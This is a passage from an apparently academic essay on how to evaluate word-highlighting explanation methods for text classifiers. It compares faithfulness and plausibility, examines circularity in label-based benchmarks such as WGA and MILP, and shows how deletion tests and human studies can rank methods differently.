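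Jacovi and Goldberg want evaluators to state which quality they are testing, and to keep people's opinions of the explanation and human gold labels out of any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Gold labels bring in beliefs about what the model should do, and an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions too.

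The argument against human opinion applies to someone who has only read the document, but not to a developer who has planted a word. She knows one fact about her classifier, even without understanding the rest of it, and can judge an explanation by that fact.

In their most worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, so an improper reason for the prediction could go unnoticed.

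They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. A system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons.

The distinction is now standard. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* lists several papers that warn against confusing the two. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, measures plausibility by overlap with human-marked words and faithfulness by the effect of removing words.

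### Ground truth about the data

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data, which is the features responsible for the correct label, from ground truth about the model, which is the features that influence its prediction even if the model has learned an accidental pattern. They test explanations against the model's behaviour, using images, tables and time series built so that they can remove a part without leaving artefacts. As in leave-one-out, a part's true importance is how much the model's output falls when they remove it.

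Planted words can supply ground truth about the model. A computed word list is closer to ground truth about the data, and human marks record what people believe about the data. People's beliefs about the data can also differ from what is true of it, as they did for "Posting" in the newsgroup posts.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer, because people who use explanations to check a model or find causes assume this association. Many popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP, break this rule.

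In one of their examples, the correct answer is $y$, the input $x_2$ is noise unrelated to $y$, and the other input is

$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

The best model adds the two inputs, which cancels the noise. If $y$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3, $x_1$ is −2 and the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to −2, so a deletion test would count $x_2$ as important even though it carries no information about $y$ by itself. Similarly, if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may use age to correct the reading. An explanation that marks age correctly describes the model, but a doctor could mistake age for a risk factor.

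This rule is hard to apply to text because words often matter only in combination. Suppose a collection has positive reviews rated 4/5 and 8/10 and negative reviews rated 2/5 and 4/10, with the same number of reviews for each rating. "4" and "5" each appear equally often in both classes, so neither is associated with the label, even though every review rated "4/5" is positive. If an evaluator applied the rule to single words, it would reject an explanation that marked the rating, so the evaluator would have to apply it to the whole phrase.

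### Using only correctly labelled documents

Evaluators can limit the test to documents that the classifier labels correctly, much as WGA does when it builds its lists. This helps because a reader's reasons for "positive" can't explain the label "negative". But a classifier can choose the correct label for the wrong reason. In the worked example, the label is correct, so the review would stay in the test and method A would still score zero. With a classifier as accurate as the one in the MiCE study, the filter would remove only about 4% of reviews.

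Filtering also makes comparisons harder. Rychener and colleagues point out that it removes different documents for different classifiers, so explanation methods tried on different classifiers are no longer tested on the same documents. Filtering removes the classifier's mistakes too, which are probably what a developer most wants to understand.

### When accuracy is enough

For QUACKIE, Rychener and colleagues rely on the stronger claim that a classifier must be using the labelled evidence if it succeeds at the task. The claim is true if nothing else in the document predicts the label.

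A simple bound shows how much accuracy can prove. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy and $b$ the best accuracy that any classifier could reach with the labelled words hidden. Hiding those words must lower this classifier's accuracy by at least $a-b$, so

$$\text{share of documents where hiding the words changes the label}\ \ge\ a-b$$

For planted words, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ is 0.5, which gives at least half of the documents. With two equally common labels, no higher guarantee is possible, because guessing would get the other half right.

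Film reviews contain much more evidence outside the marked words. Suppose one classifier is 96 per cent accurate, and another trained with the marked words hidden reaches 90 per cent. The bound then guarantees only that the marked words matter in at least 6 per cent of reviews. Even this figure may be too high, since a better classifier might exceed 90 per cent without those words. QUACKIE has the same problem, since its RoBERTa classifier often answered yes even without the decisive sentence.

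### Trust as the goal

Another possible reply is that plausibility is the right aim. The IDC paper defines important words as those that influence an expert's choice of label, and claims that users trust a model more when its explanations match their expectations. But it also describes explanation methods as finding the words the classifier used, so it treats a match with the expert as evidence about the classifier.

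Some evidence supports putting users' needs first. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that end users cared more about whether they could understand an explanation in practice than about its technical accuracy. None of them asked how the algorithm worked. But one expert in the study warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. An explanation can also be easy to understand without matching people's expectations. For example, anyone can understand that a classifier relied on "7/10", even if that surprises them.

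More trust is useful only if the classifier deserves it. Suppose someone writes, "Moving and superb. I can't believe a critic gave this 4/10." A classifier that follows ratings would probably call this review negative. A user could have anticipated this mistake from method A's explanations, but not from method B's.

Evidence from other settings also suggests that people trust explanations too easily. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which language models' explanations of their own answers often persuaded people even when the answers were wrong. Haufe and colleagues cite research in which people accepted an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct. These results may not carry over to highlighted words, but they make it risky to treat people's trust in an explanation as a sign that it is good.

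### Different purposes need different standards

A developer who is debugging a classifier needs faithful explanations. Method B would not show her that the classifier relies on ratings, so she might release it without fixing it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested explanations for this use by showing people explanations of a good and a bad classifier and asking which seemed more reasonable. The test works when the worse classifier's reasons are also stranger, but it could mislead if the classifier that relied on ratings was more accurate.

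An audit also requires explanations that are faithful and that the affected person can understand. In a 2025 judgment on automated credit decisions, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) required companies to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The court also said it might be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" gives that kind of information about a text classifier.

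*ExSum* (2022) suggests that plausibility can help to choose between equally faithful methods when explanations are shown to ordinary users. For instance, a display could highlight "7/10" as one phrase instead of only the "7".

Plausibility is enough when the user only wants help with reading. Bastings and colleagues give text annotation as an example. Someone marking insults in a long comment benefits from highlights on the insults, whichever words the classifier relied on, so human marks are the right standard for judging the highlights. A researcher looking for causes of a disease needs ground truth about the data, because a faithful account of the model could lead to the wrong conclusion about age.

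### Checking a particular classifier

Human marks are a fair test of an explanation's faithfulness only if the classifier uses the marked words. A tester can check this by changing those words and the suspected shortcut separately, while keeping the text natural. The table gives invented figures for the classifier's confidence that the review is positive.

| Words of opinion | With 7/10 | With 4/10 | No rating |
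|---|---|---|---|
| moving, superb | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| dull, poor | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

When the review includes "7/10", replacing the praise lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.07, while changing the rating to "4/10" lowers it by 0.83. Without a rating, replacing the praise lowers it by 0.82. The reader's marks would therefore be a reasonable standard for reviews without ratings but not for reviews with them. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly suggest measuring how faithful a method is on particular kinds of input, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful on all inputs.

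This check has to be independent of the explanation method being tested. MiCE uses gradients to choose which words to replace, so it could miss a cue that gradients don't reveal, but any change of label is still observed directly from the classifier. MiCE takes about 15 seconds per film review, or roughly four hours for a thousand.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) describes a check for cancer reports that takes less work. The study assumes that experts' marks are plausible, then tests whether the classifier makes the same prediction from the marked passages alone. In preliminary experiments, a strict threshold on sufficiency scores removed roughly 88 per cent of the passages that led to wrong predictions. The right threshold is uncertain, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* points out that high and low sufficiency scores have no clear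 absolute meaning. A classifier may also be able to make a prediction from a passage alone but ignore that passage in the full report.

Recall is fair if the classifier uses every word that the reader marked, but precision is fair only if the classifier uses no other words. The figures for reviews without ratings suggest that the classifier uses "moving" and "superb" at least as a pair, but it may also use "story" or "acting". To justify precision, the tester would have to keep the marked words, vary the rest of the review and confirm that the classifier's confidence hardly changes.

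## Whether labels made with one explanation method favour its relatives

Labels are a fair standard only if they are independent of the explanation methods being evaluated. WGA, the IDC procedure that agreed best with people, finds important words by multiplying gradients by filter responses in a convolutional classifier. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP scored highest against WGA's labels. All four can be written as some form of gradient multiplied by some form of input, and Khaleel and colleagues applied them to a classifier of the same design as WGA's. These methods may therefore score highly partly because they resemble WGA.

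The methods closely resemble each other. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that LRP and DeepLIFT multiply the input by a modified gradient, which uses a ratio in place of each unit's slope. For LRP, the ratio is the unit's output divided by its input, and it equals the slope in networks where LRP reduces to gradient times input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence differently. Ancona and colleagues left out saliency maps, which ignore the sign of the gradient, from their comparison for that reason.

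Methods that share WGA's formula get credit for making the same mistakes as WGA. Sharing a network is less of a problem, because if WGA's labels reflect which words the explained network uses, any faithful explanation of that network should match them. It does put Hierarchical Attention at a disadvantage, because that method has its own network. Khaleel and colleagues don't make clear whether WGA used the same network they later explained or another one of the same design.

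### Averaging any method into a ground truth

Suppose a researcher averages an explanation method's scores for each word over a collection of documents and treats the high-scoring words as the ground truth. Averaging removes errors that vary from document to document but keeps those the method makes everywhere. In an invented example, the classifier uses only the word "superb". Method A and its relative also mark "Hollywood" in every review, and method B also marks "film".

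| Source of the labels | Important words | Precision of A | Precision of A's relative | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier used | superb | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A's average scores | superb, Hollywood | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B's average scores | superb, film | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three methods are equally good, but whichever one supplies the labels wins, along with its relatives.

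Results from *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) show how large this effect can be. The study measured how similarly six methods ranked the words of the same text, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for a DistilBERT classifier of film-review sentences, with three of the methods treated in turn as the truth. Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

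| Method tested | Integrated Gradients as truth | DeepLIFT as truth | LIME as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.05 | – | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.06 | – |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Deep-SHAP ranks last when Integrated Gradients is treated as the ground truth and first when DeepLIFT is. Neely and colleagues excluded comparisons between each method and its own SHAP version from their averages, calling them "biased by algorithmic similarity". They advise against using agreement between methods to test quality at all.

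Tau depends on the order of all the words, so these correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement about the most important ones. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives an example in which nearly every method highlighted "technically" but the average correlation was only 0.01. IDC compares sets of marked words, so this problem affects it less.

Agreement between related methods is also weak evidence that any of them is right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to rank 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small. The rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing those features.

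Averaging SHAP scores over many sentences further reduced their accuracy. Among features active in a given sentence, the scores for that sentence correlated weakly with the direction of each feature's effect, at 0.09 to 0.14. The averaged scores correlated at −0.31 to −0.44, so they tended to give the wrong direction. WGA may avoid some of this problem because it averages within each class. These results are also for internal features rather than words.

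### What the MILP labels add

Khaleel and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of circularity, which is that WGA and MILP work very differently but lead to the same conclusion about which methods are best. MILP builds its lists from word counts without a classifier, so the errors of a gradient method can't affect them. Saliency maps and attention still come last under MILP, as they do under WGA. If the other four methods led only because they resemble WGA, the same two would probably not have come last under MILP. Hybrid adds little to this argument because its candidate words come from WGA.

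The reply is convincing about the order of the three groups, but it leaves two gaps. First, MILP shares some of WGA's other biases, since both give each word a fixed label and learn from the same collection as the explained classifier. Second, the comparison includes no strong method from another family. Khaleel and colleagues did not test methods such as LIME and leave-one-out, which favouritism would harm most. Saliency maps and attention have other weaknesses that could put them last under any fair standard.

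### Comparing the size of the lead

If WGA favours its relatives, their lead should be larger under WGA than under MILP, and it is. The average kappa of the four leading methods is about 1.8 times that of saliency maps under WGA (0.58 to 0.33) and about 1.5 times under MILP (0.25 to 0.17). Rounding can't explain the whole difference. If the ratio without favouritism were 1.5, the leading methods would have a kappa of about 0.49 under WGA, so favouritism would add about 0.10.

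Neely and colleagues' results suggest that labels made with one explanation method can widen a related method's lead without changing the order. For an LSTM on film-review sentences, the correlation for Integrated Gradients was 6.3 times that for attention when DeepLIFT's explanations were treated as correct, but only 3.7 times when LIME's were. Attention ranked last in both cases.

The other explanation is that MILP's labels are poor. They barely agreed with the two annotators, although that was on product reviews. But purely random errors wouldn't change the ratio between the kappas. If a program kept each WGA label with probability one half and otherwise drew a new label at random, marking the same share of words overall, every kappa would halve. The values 0.58 and 0.33 would become 0.29 and 0.165, and their ratio would still be about 1.8.

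MILP could easily make errors that help saliency maps more than the other methods, which would lower the ratio. For example, one odd review in the training data can force "great" onto MILP's negative list, next to "dull". In the negative review "A great cast, but the script is dull", a saliency map that ignores the sign of the gradient might then mark both words and get a perfect score, while LRP might correctly mark only "dull" and get a recall of one half. With the correct list, LRP would get the perfect score and the saliency map would get a precision of one half.

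Different cut-offs could also account for some of the change in the ratio, because marking too many words lowers precision and usually kappa. If the counts are pooled, recall divided by precision equals the number of words a method marked divided by the number labelled in the standard. By this estimate, saliency maps marked about 50 per cent more words than LRP under WGA but only about 16 per cent more under MILP.

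The ratios are therefore consistent with moderate favouritism or with none. They give no reason to doubt that the leading methods beat saliency maps on this network, but favouritism may account for part of the lead under WGA.

### Using confidence to support the labels

IDC is circular in another way. Khaleel and colleagues present it as an evaluation that doesn't rely on accuracy or confidence, but they support its labels partly by showing that confidence falls when they remove the listed words. This test gives the labels much support only if it is reliable, and if it is, a developer could apply it directly to explanations and skip the labels.

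This dilemma is slightly overstated, because checking a whole list is less demanding than ranking methods that perform similarly. A deletion test might be too crude to separate LRP from DeepLIFT but good enough to expose a list of useless words. For MILP, the check provides new information, because its procedure did not guarantee that a neural classifier would depend on the listed words.

The result is much less surprising for WGA, which selects words that raised the class score in one convolutional classifier. Removing those words lowered the confidence of another classifier of the same design, or possibly the same classifier. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input and leave-one-out are identical when a network behaves linearly. For such a network, selecting words by a score like WGA's is close to selecting the words whose deletion lowers the output most.

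Even for MILP, the check applies only to all the listed words together. A list containing both "dull", which matters greatly, and "Norway", which doesn't matter, could still cause a large fall. The check also can't show which important words the list leaves out, or whether "great" is labelled correctly in a particular sentence. These errors determine an explanation's precision and recall.

Deletion tests also favour certain explanation methods. Leave-one-out is optimal by definition when a test deletes single words, but deletion tests favour other methods too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Marg averages the classifier's output over likely replacements for a word, as predicted by a language model, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the other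 words with padding. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| How the test changes the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods. That conclusion is stronger than their results justify, since padding the unimportant words tests sufficiency, while the other two tests are closer to comprehensiveness. HEDGE also came last in all four tests that deleted or replaced the top words, so the results of those tests were partly consistent.

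### Other standards taken from models

Bastings and colleagues list other substitutes for ground truth, including gradients, internal representations, changes in predicted probability and surrogate models (simpler copies of the model under study). They say these substitutes have led to differing recommendations.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, one of the cited studies, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) use a network's internal values as evidence of its reasoning. They train several networks of the same design from different random starting points and add others with random weights. For each document, they measure how much the internal values of two networks differ and how much the explanations for those networks differ. An explanation method does well if the two differences rise and fall together. They also apply this test to pairs of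 documents in a single network.

Comparing two networks' internal values avoids a weakness of comparing only their labels, since networks can reach the same label in different ways. But it may favour methods that use those internal values, because a gradient depends on them directly, whereas LIME's scores change only if the outputs change. Two networks could also store the same information in different units, so their internal values could differ even when they use the same words. Atanasova and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods, though they also tested agreement with human marks, the effect of masking words, and how well explanations predict confidence.

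Bastings and colleagues report that another team cited this work when choosing to average the gradient over a word's dimensions, and then found planted single words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. The averaged gradient also did badly when Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT.

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) train a smaller network to imitate a language model, in one case with 4 layers instead of 16, and measure how well the explanations of the two networks correlate. This assumes that a copy with similar outputs produces them in a similar way. An explanation method that always marked nouns, regardless of the network, would get a perfect score.

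*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that attention patterns become similar across models of different sizes, but the importance of the inputs does not. This is a reason to be cautious about both internal values and surrogates, because a standard based on one kind of similarity between models may be a poor guide to another.

### Controls that would decide the question

The most direct control is to make labels with unrelated explanation methods and see whether each family does best on its own labels. A researcher could keep the rest of WGA's procedure, replace its scores with averages from LIME or leave-one-out, and set the thresholds so that every list marks the same share of words. If $\kappa_{AB}$ is the score of a method from family $A$ on labels from family $B$, then

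$$F=(\kappa_{AA}-\kappa_{BA})-(\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BB})$$

measures favouritism. If method $A$ is simply better, it leads by a similar amount on both sets of labels and $F$ is near zero. The method that produced the labels should be left out, with a close relative tested in its place.

The figures from Neely and colleagues are enough for a rough version of this calculation, using tau instead of kappa and without averaging over a collection. Grad-SHAP represents the family of Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP represents the family of DeepLIFT. On DistilBERT, $F$ is (0.50 − 0.04) − (0.05 − 0.45), or 0.86. On the LSTM, it is 0.17, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar rankings. Favouritism therefore depends heavily on the network. Ancona and colleagues found that all their methods, including leave-one-out, were practically equivalent on a very shallow classifier of film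 reviews. IDC's network has one convolutional layer, so favouritism may be small there, but the same labelling procedure could be much less fair on a deeper network.

Another control is to make the labels with a classifier of a different design and keep explaining the same network. Changing the explained network too would be uninformative, since Bastings and colleagues found that the best method for an LSTM can be a poor one for BERT. WGA needs convolutional filters, so the labelling would need a more general method, such as average leave-one-out scores. All the kappas would probably fall, because different classifiers use different words. If the leading methods' kappas fell much more than LIME's, their earlier lead would have depended partly on the labelling classifier and the explained network sharing a design.

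Separate data would test whether the labels and explanations reflect the same chance patterns in the training set. If an actor's name appears only in positive training reviews, WGA's classifier and the explained classifier may both learn it, and their agreement on the name would look like success. A researcher could train the labelling classifier on one part of the collection and the explained classifier on another, then compare labels with explanations on a third. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* similarly scores its explanations only on sentences that it didn't use for training or for choosing settings. The MILP lists should come from the same part as WGA's, because otherwise a difference between the two could come from the documents instead of the procedure.

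## Whether different tests rank the methods alike

Even two deletion tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review contains the phrases "not funny" and "fell flat", and a classifier's confidence that the review is negative is 0.9 if at least one phrase is intact and 0.1 otherwise.

| Marked words | Confidence without them | Confidence with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
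|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, funny | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| not, fell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| not, funny, fell, flat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

Lower scores are better for sufficiency, so "not funny" beats the pair "not" and "fell". Higher scores are better for comprehensiveness, which reverses the order. Neither result is a mistake, because "not funny" is a complete reason for the label but the classifier can do without it, while deleting "not" and "fell" breaks both reasons even though the two words together mean nothing. The tests conflict because of the two-word limit, since an explanation that marks all four words gets the best score on both. Human marks wouldn't settle which pair is better. If a reader marked all four words, both pairs would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

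### Why faithfulness allows conflicting tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the tests put in opposite orders. Ties don't count. The review above is enough to prove this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their own proof adds a third test, infidelity, which checks whether the importance scores predict how the output changes:

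$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. A lower value is better. In their example, the input has four features and each change removes one of them. With confidence rescaled to 1 on the full input, removing each feature alone lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The two deletion tests use the two highest-scoring features.

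| Explanation | Importance scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation does best on one test. Explanation A consists of the exact leave-one-out scores, so it has the best possible infidelity, but it comes last on both of the other tests. The loss from removing one feature can be a poor predictor of the loss from removing two.

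One constructed example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that reversals are common. Shanklin and colleagues focus on why reversals happen. They argue that an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and that highlighted words don't specify one. A user could take the highlights to mean that the label depends on these words, or that these words are enough for the label. "Not funny" is wrong on the first reading and right on the second. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, while infidelity tests a numerical prediction. The tests share a general idea of faithfulness but differ in the details, so more careful measurement wouldn't make them agree.

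On this view, the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for. The case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one, and an applicant looking for an error in her file would want to know that. However, scoring each factor only by the effect of removing it would miss redundant factors.

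I find this persuasive for the review with "not funny", where the two tests plainly measure different things. It explains less of the disagreement in real experiments, some of which comes from measurement problems such as classifiers reacting oddly to texts with gaps. Shanklin and colleagues accept that choosing what replaces removed features could belong to either category. Under their framework, a test of faithfulness must also use the model's output on the original or altered input, which rules out precision against human marks or a word list.

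### Winners and losers in published tests

The next table shows results from five kinds of test. The scores are in different units, so only the order within a row matters. The planted-word scores are averages over the three planting rules, calculated from the results Bastings and colleagues report for film-review sentences. The first row leaves out beam search, which optimises the measure directly.

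| Test | Classifier | Texts | Highest | Lowest, apart from random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | RoBERTa | Film-review sentences | LIME 0.68, SHAP 0.61 | Gradient length 0.33 |
| IDC word lists (WGA) | Convolutional | Film-review sentences | LRP 0.59; DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM 0.58 | Attention 0.16, saliency map 0.33 |
| TextFocus | DistilBERT | Film-review sentences | Integrated Gradients 0.92, LIME 0.90 | DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, gradient times input and averaged gradient, about 0.5 |
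| Planted words | BERT | Film-review sentences | Gradient length 0.99, LIME 0.88 | Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, 0.39 |
| Planted words | LSTM | Film-review sentences | LIME 0.90, gradient times input 0.89 | Averaged gradient 0.26 |
| Hybrid documents | LSTM | Newsgroup posts | LIMSSE 0.83, LRP 0.79 | Gradient length 0.25 |

The rankings conflict most noticeably for DeepLIFT and gradients. DeepLIFT ties with Integrated Gradients in IDC but is near chance in TextFocus, where Integrated Gradients does best. Plain gradients do badly in IDC, yet gradient length finds nearly every planted word in BERT. The rows differ in much more than the test, so these conflicts don't show that the tests contradict each other.

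The classifier is the most obvious difference, and it can reverse a ranking by itself. The two rows for planted words use the same test, texts and explanation methods, but gradient length falls from 0.99 on BERT to 0.65 on the LSTM, while gradient times input rises from 0.39 to 0.89. The difference in classifiers could account for the whole conflict over DeepLIFT, since IDC used a network with one convolutional layer and DistilBERT is much deeper. The software could also be responsible. DeepLIFT's scores should add up to the right total, a property called completeness. Mariotti and colleagues used completeness to decide how many steps or samples a method needed, raising the number until the error was below 1 per cent. DeepLIFT has no such number to adjust, so a large error would suggest that its rules don't suit the network, though a small error wouldn't prove that the scores were right.

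"The gradient" also covers several methods, because researchers reduce a word's gradient to one number in different ways. Mariotti and colleagues averaged its dimensions to get signed scores. But the sign of that average only shows whether the output would rise if every dimension of the embedding increased by the same amount, which has little to do with whether the word supports the label. The averaged gradient also did badly with planted words, so the two tests agree about it. The apparent conflict is with a different version of the gradient.

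Gradient length would probably have done no better in TextFocus, for a reason unrelated to its ability to find decisive words. It is never negative, so the two negative amounts in the TextFocus formula vanish and the score becomes

$$\frac{P_T}{P_T+P_O}$$

where $P_T$ and $P_O$ are the positive amounts in the target sentences and in the others. If both halves of the text contain equally strong evidence for their own classes, this equals 0.5. A method could find every decisive word in every sentence and still look random. Planted words don't expose this weakness, because there the main task is to find the words that matter and their direction is usually not in doubt.

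The choice of baseline affects both explanation methods and the tests used to rank them. It changes how many planted words Integrated Gradients finds in BERT. In a deletion test, the baseline is whatever the tester puts in place of the removed words. An insertion test restores features in order of importance and measures how quickly the output recovers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the rankings from both tests are highly sensitive to the baseline. Two laboratories could therefore run deletion tests on the same classifier and recommend different methods because they replaced the removed words differently.

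Mariotti and colleagues chose each method's baseline by its TextFocus score and then reported TextFocus scores with that baseline. This gives a small advantage to the methods that need a baseline. That advantage can't explain the success of Integrated Gradients, because it did well with all five baseline tokens, including padding and the mask symbol.

This result is hard to reconcile with the planted-word test, in which Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines found at most two thirds of the planted words in BERT. The tests may disagree because they score different units. TextFocus adds up scores by sentence, so an explanation of "the plot is dull" does well even if it gives most of the credit to "plot" rather than "dull". A planted-word test would count the same error as a miss. But DistilBERT and BERT are also different networks, and invented tokens are unlike ordinary words, so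 the effect of the scoring unit needs to be tested directly.

Tests also differ in whether they use the words' scores or only a set of marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* separates "hard" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need a cut-off, from "soft" versions. Soft comprehensiveness perturbs words in proportion to their scores, so an explanation that gives "dull" 0.9 and "plot" 0.1 no longer counts the same as one that gives them 0.5 each.

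### Comparing deletion scores with people's guesses

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, avoided many of these problems by running two deletion tests and a test with people on the same explanations. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. One deletion test measured the switching point, the share of words that must go before the label changes. The other was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the fall in confidence as the top words go one by one:

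$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k)\big]$$

with $K=10$, averaged over documents. For the other test, crowd workers saw a text with its top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed which label the classifier had given. This is different from asking people to mark their own reasons. The sample included many wrong labels, and workers had to predict the classifier's mistakes as well. Nguyen collected 15,300 guesses, five for each highlighted text. The table gives the results for a small feedforward network.

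| Explanation method | Posts: AOPC | Posts: switching point | Posts: correct guesses | Films: AOPC | Films: switching point | Films: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.142 | 22% | 79% | 0.244 | 6.4% | 85% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.142 | 27% | 74% | 0.244 | 6.4% | 87% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.139 | 26% | 76% | 0.243 | 6.6% | 85% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.128 | 53% | 74% | 0.213 | 20% | 80% |
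| Random | 0.011 | 89% | 62% | 0.008 | 68% | 52% |

Random words rank last on all three tests, and on films LIME with 500 samples ranks next to last on all three. The order of the best methods differs between tests. On newsgroup posts, leave-one-out has the highest AOPC by a small margin, but the gradient needs clearly fewer deletions to change the label. AOPC covers only the first ten words, while the switching point depends on the ranking much further down, where leave-one-out may do worse because it scores each word separately.

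The gradient also did well in Nguyen's tests. Nguyen kept its sign, and the network seems to have taken one number per word as input instead of an embedding. If so, the gradient for each word did not have to be reduced from a vector to a score. This fits the suspicion that the reduction causes some of the gradient's failures elsewhere, although Nguyen's network was also much simpler than BERT.

The tests agreed much less on individual explanations than on averages. Nguyen calls the correlations between deletion scores and the share of correct guesses moderate, but the largest was 0.37. For one group of correctly labelled newsgroup posts, the correlations had the wrong sign, at 0.13 for the switching point and −0.16 for AOPC. With five workers per text, the share of correct guesses can take only six values, which weakens any correlation.

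Classifier confidence further weakens the agreement between deletion tests and tests of how well people guess the label. When the network was more confident, its label took more deletions to change, so the explanation scored worse on the deletion test. People also guessed confident labels more accurately, so the same explanation scored better on the guessing test. In a regression for film reviews that allowed for confidence and whether the label was right, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of words deleted before the label switched was associated with a 3.7-point decrease in correct guesses. These factors together explained only 18 per cent of the variation in correct guesses, so deletion scores were a poor guide to how useful a particular explanation would be.

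Tests can disagree even when each one measures correctly. In one email from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". These words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and it took few deletions to change the classifier's label. Workers saw that the email came from an atheist discussion and guessed wrongly that the classifier had labeled it atheism. The highlights were accurate by the deletion test, but they didn't help people who didn't know how common the words were in each newsgroup.

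Nguyen also damaged good explanations by replacing some of the top ten words with random ones. When eight of the ten were replaced, AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and correct guesses on one group of correctly labelled reviews fell from 94 to 74 per cent. The tests agree when one explanation is much worse than another, but they are less useful for choosing between two good methods, which is the purpose of most comparisons.

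### Running several tests together since 2024

Researchers now often report several tests at once, and are commonly advised to. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which faithfulness measures correlated weakly and the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. *XAI-Units* (2025) treats most such measures as a rough guide to how methods compare, because without known answers they can't show how good a method is in absolute terms.

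User studies can also rank methods differently depending on which quality participants rate. Cesarini and colleagues found that people considered explanations of a whole text classifier more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single documents, but less practical.

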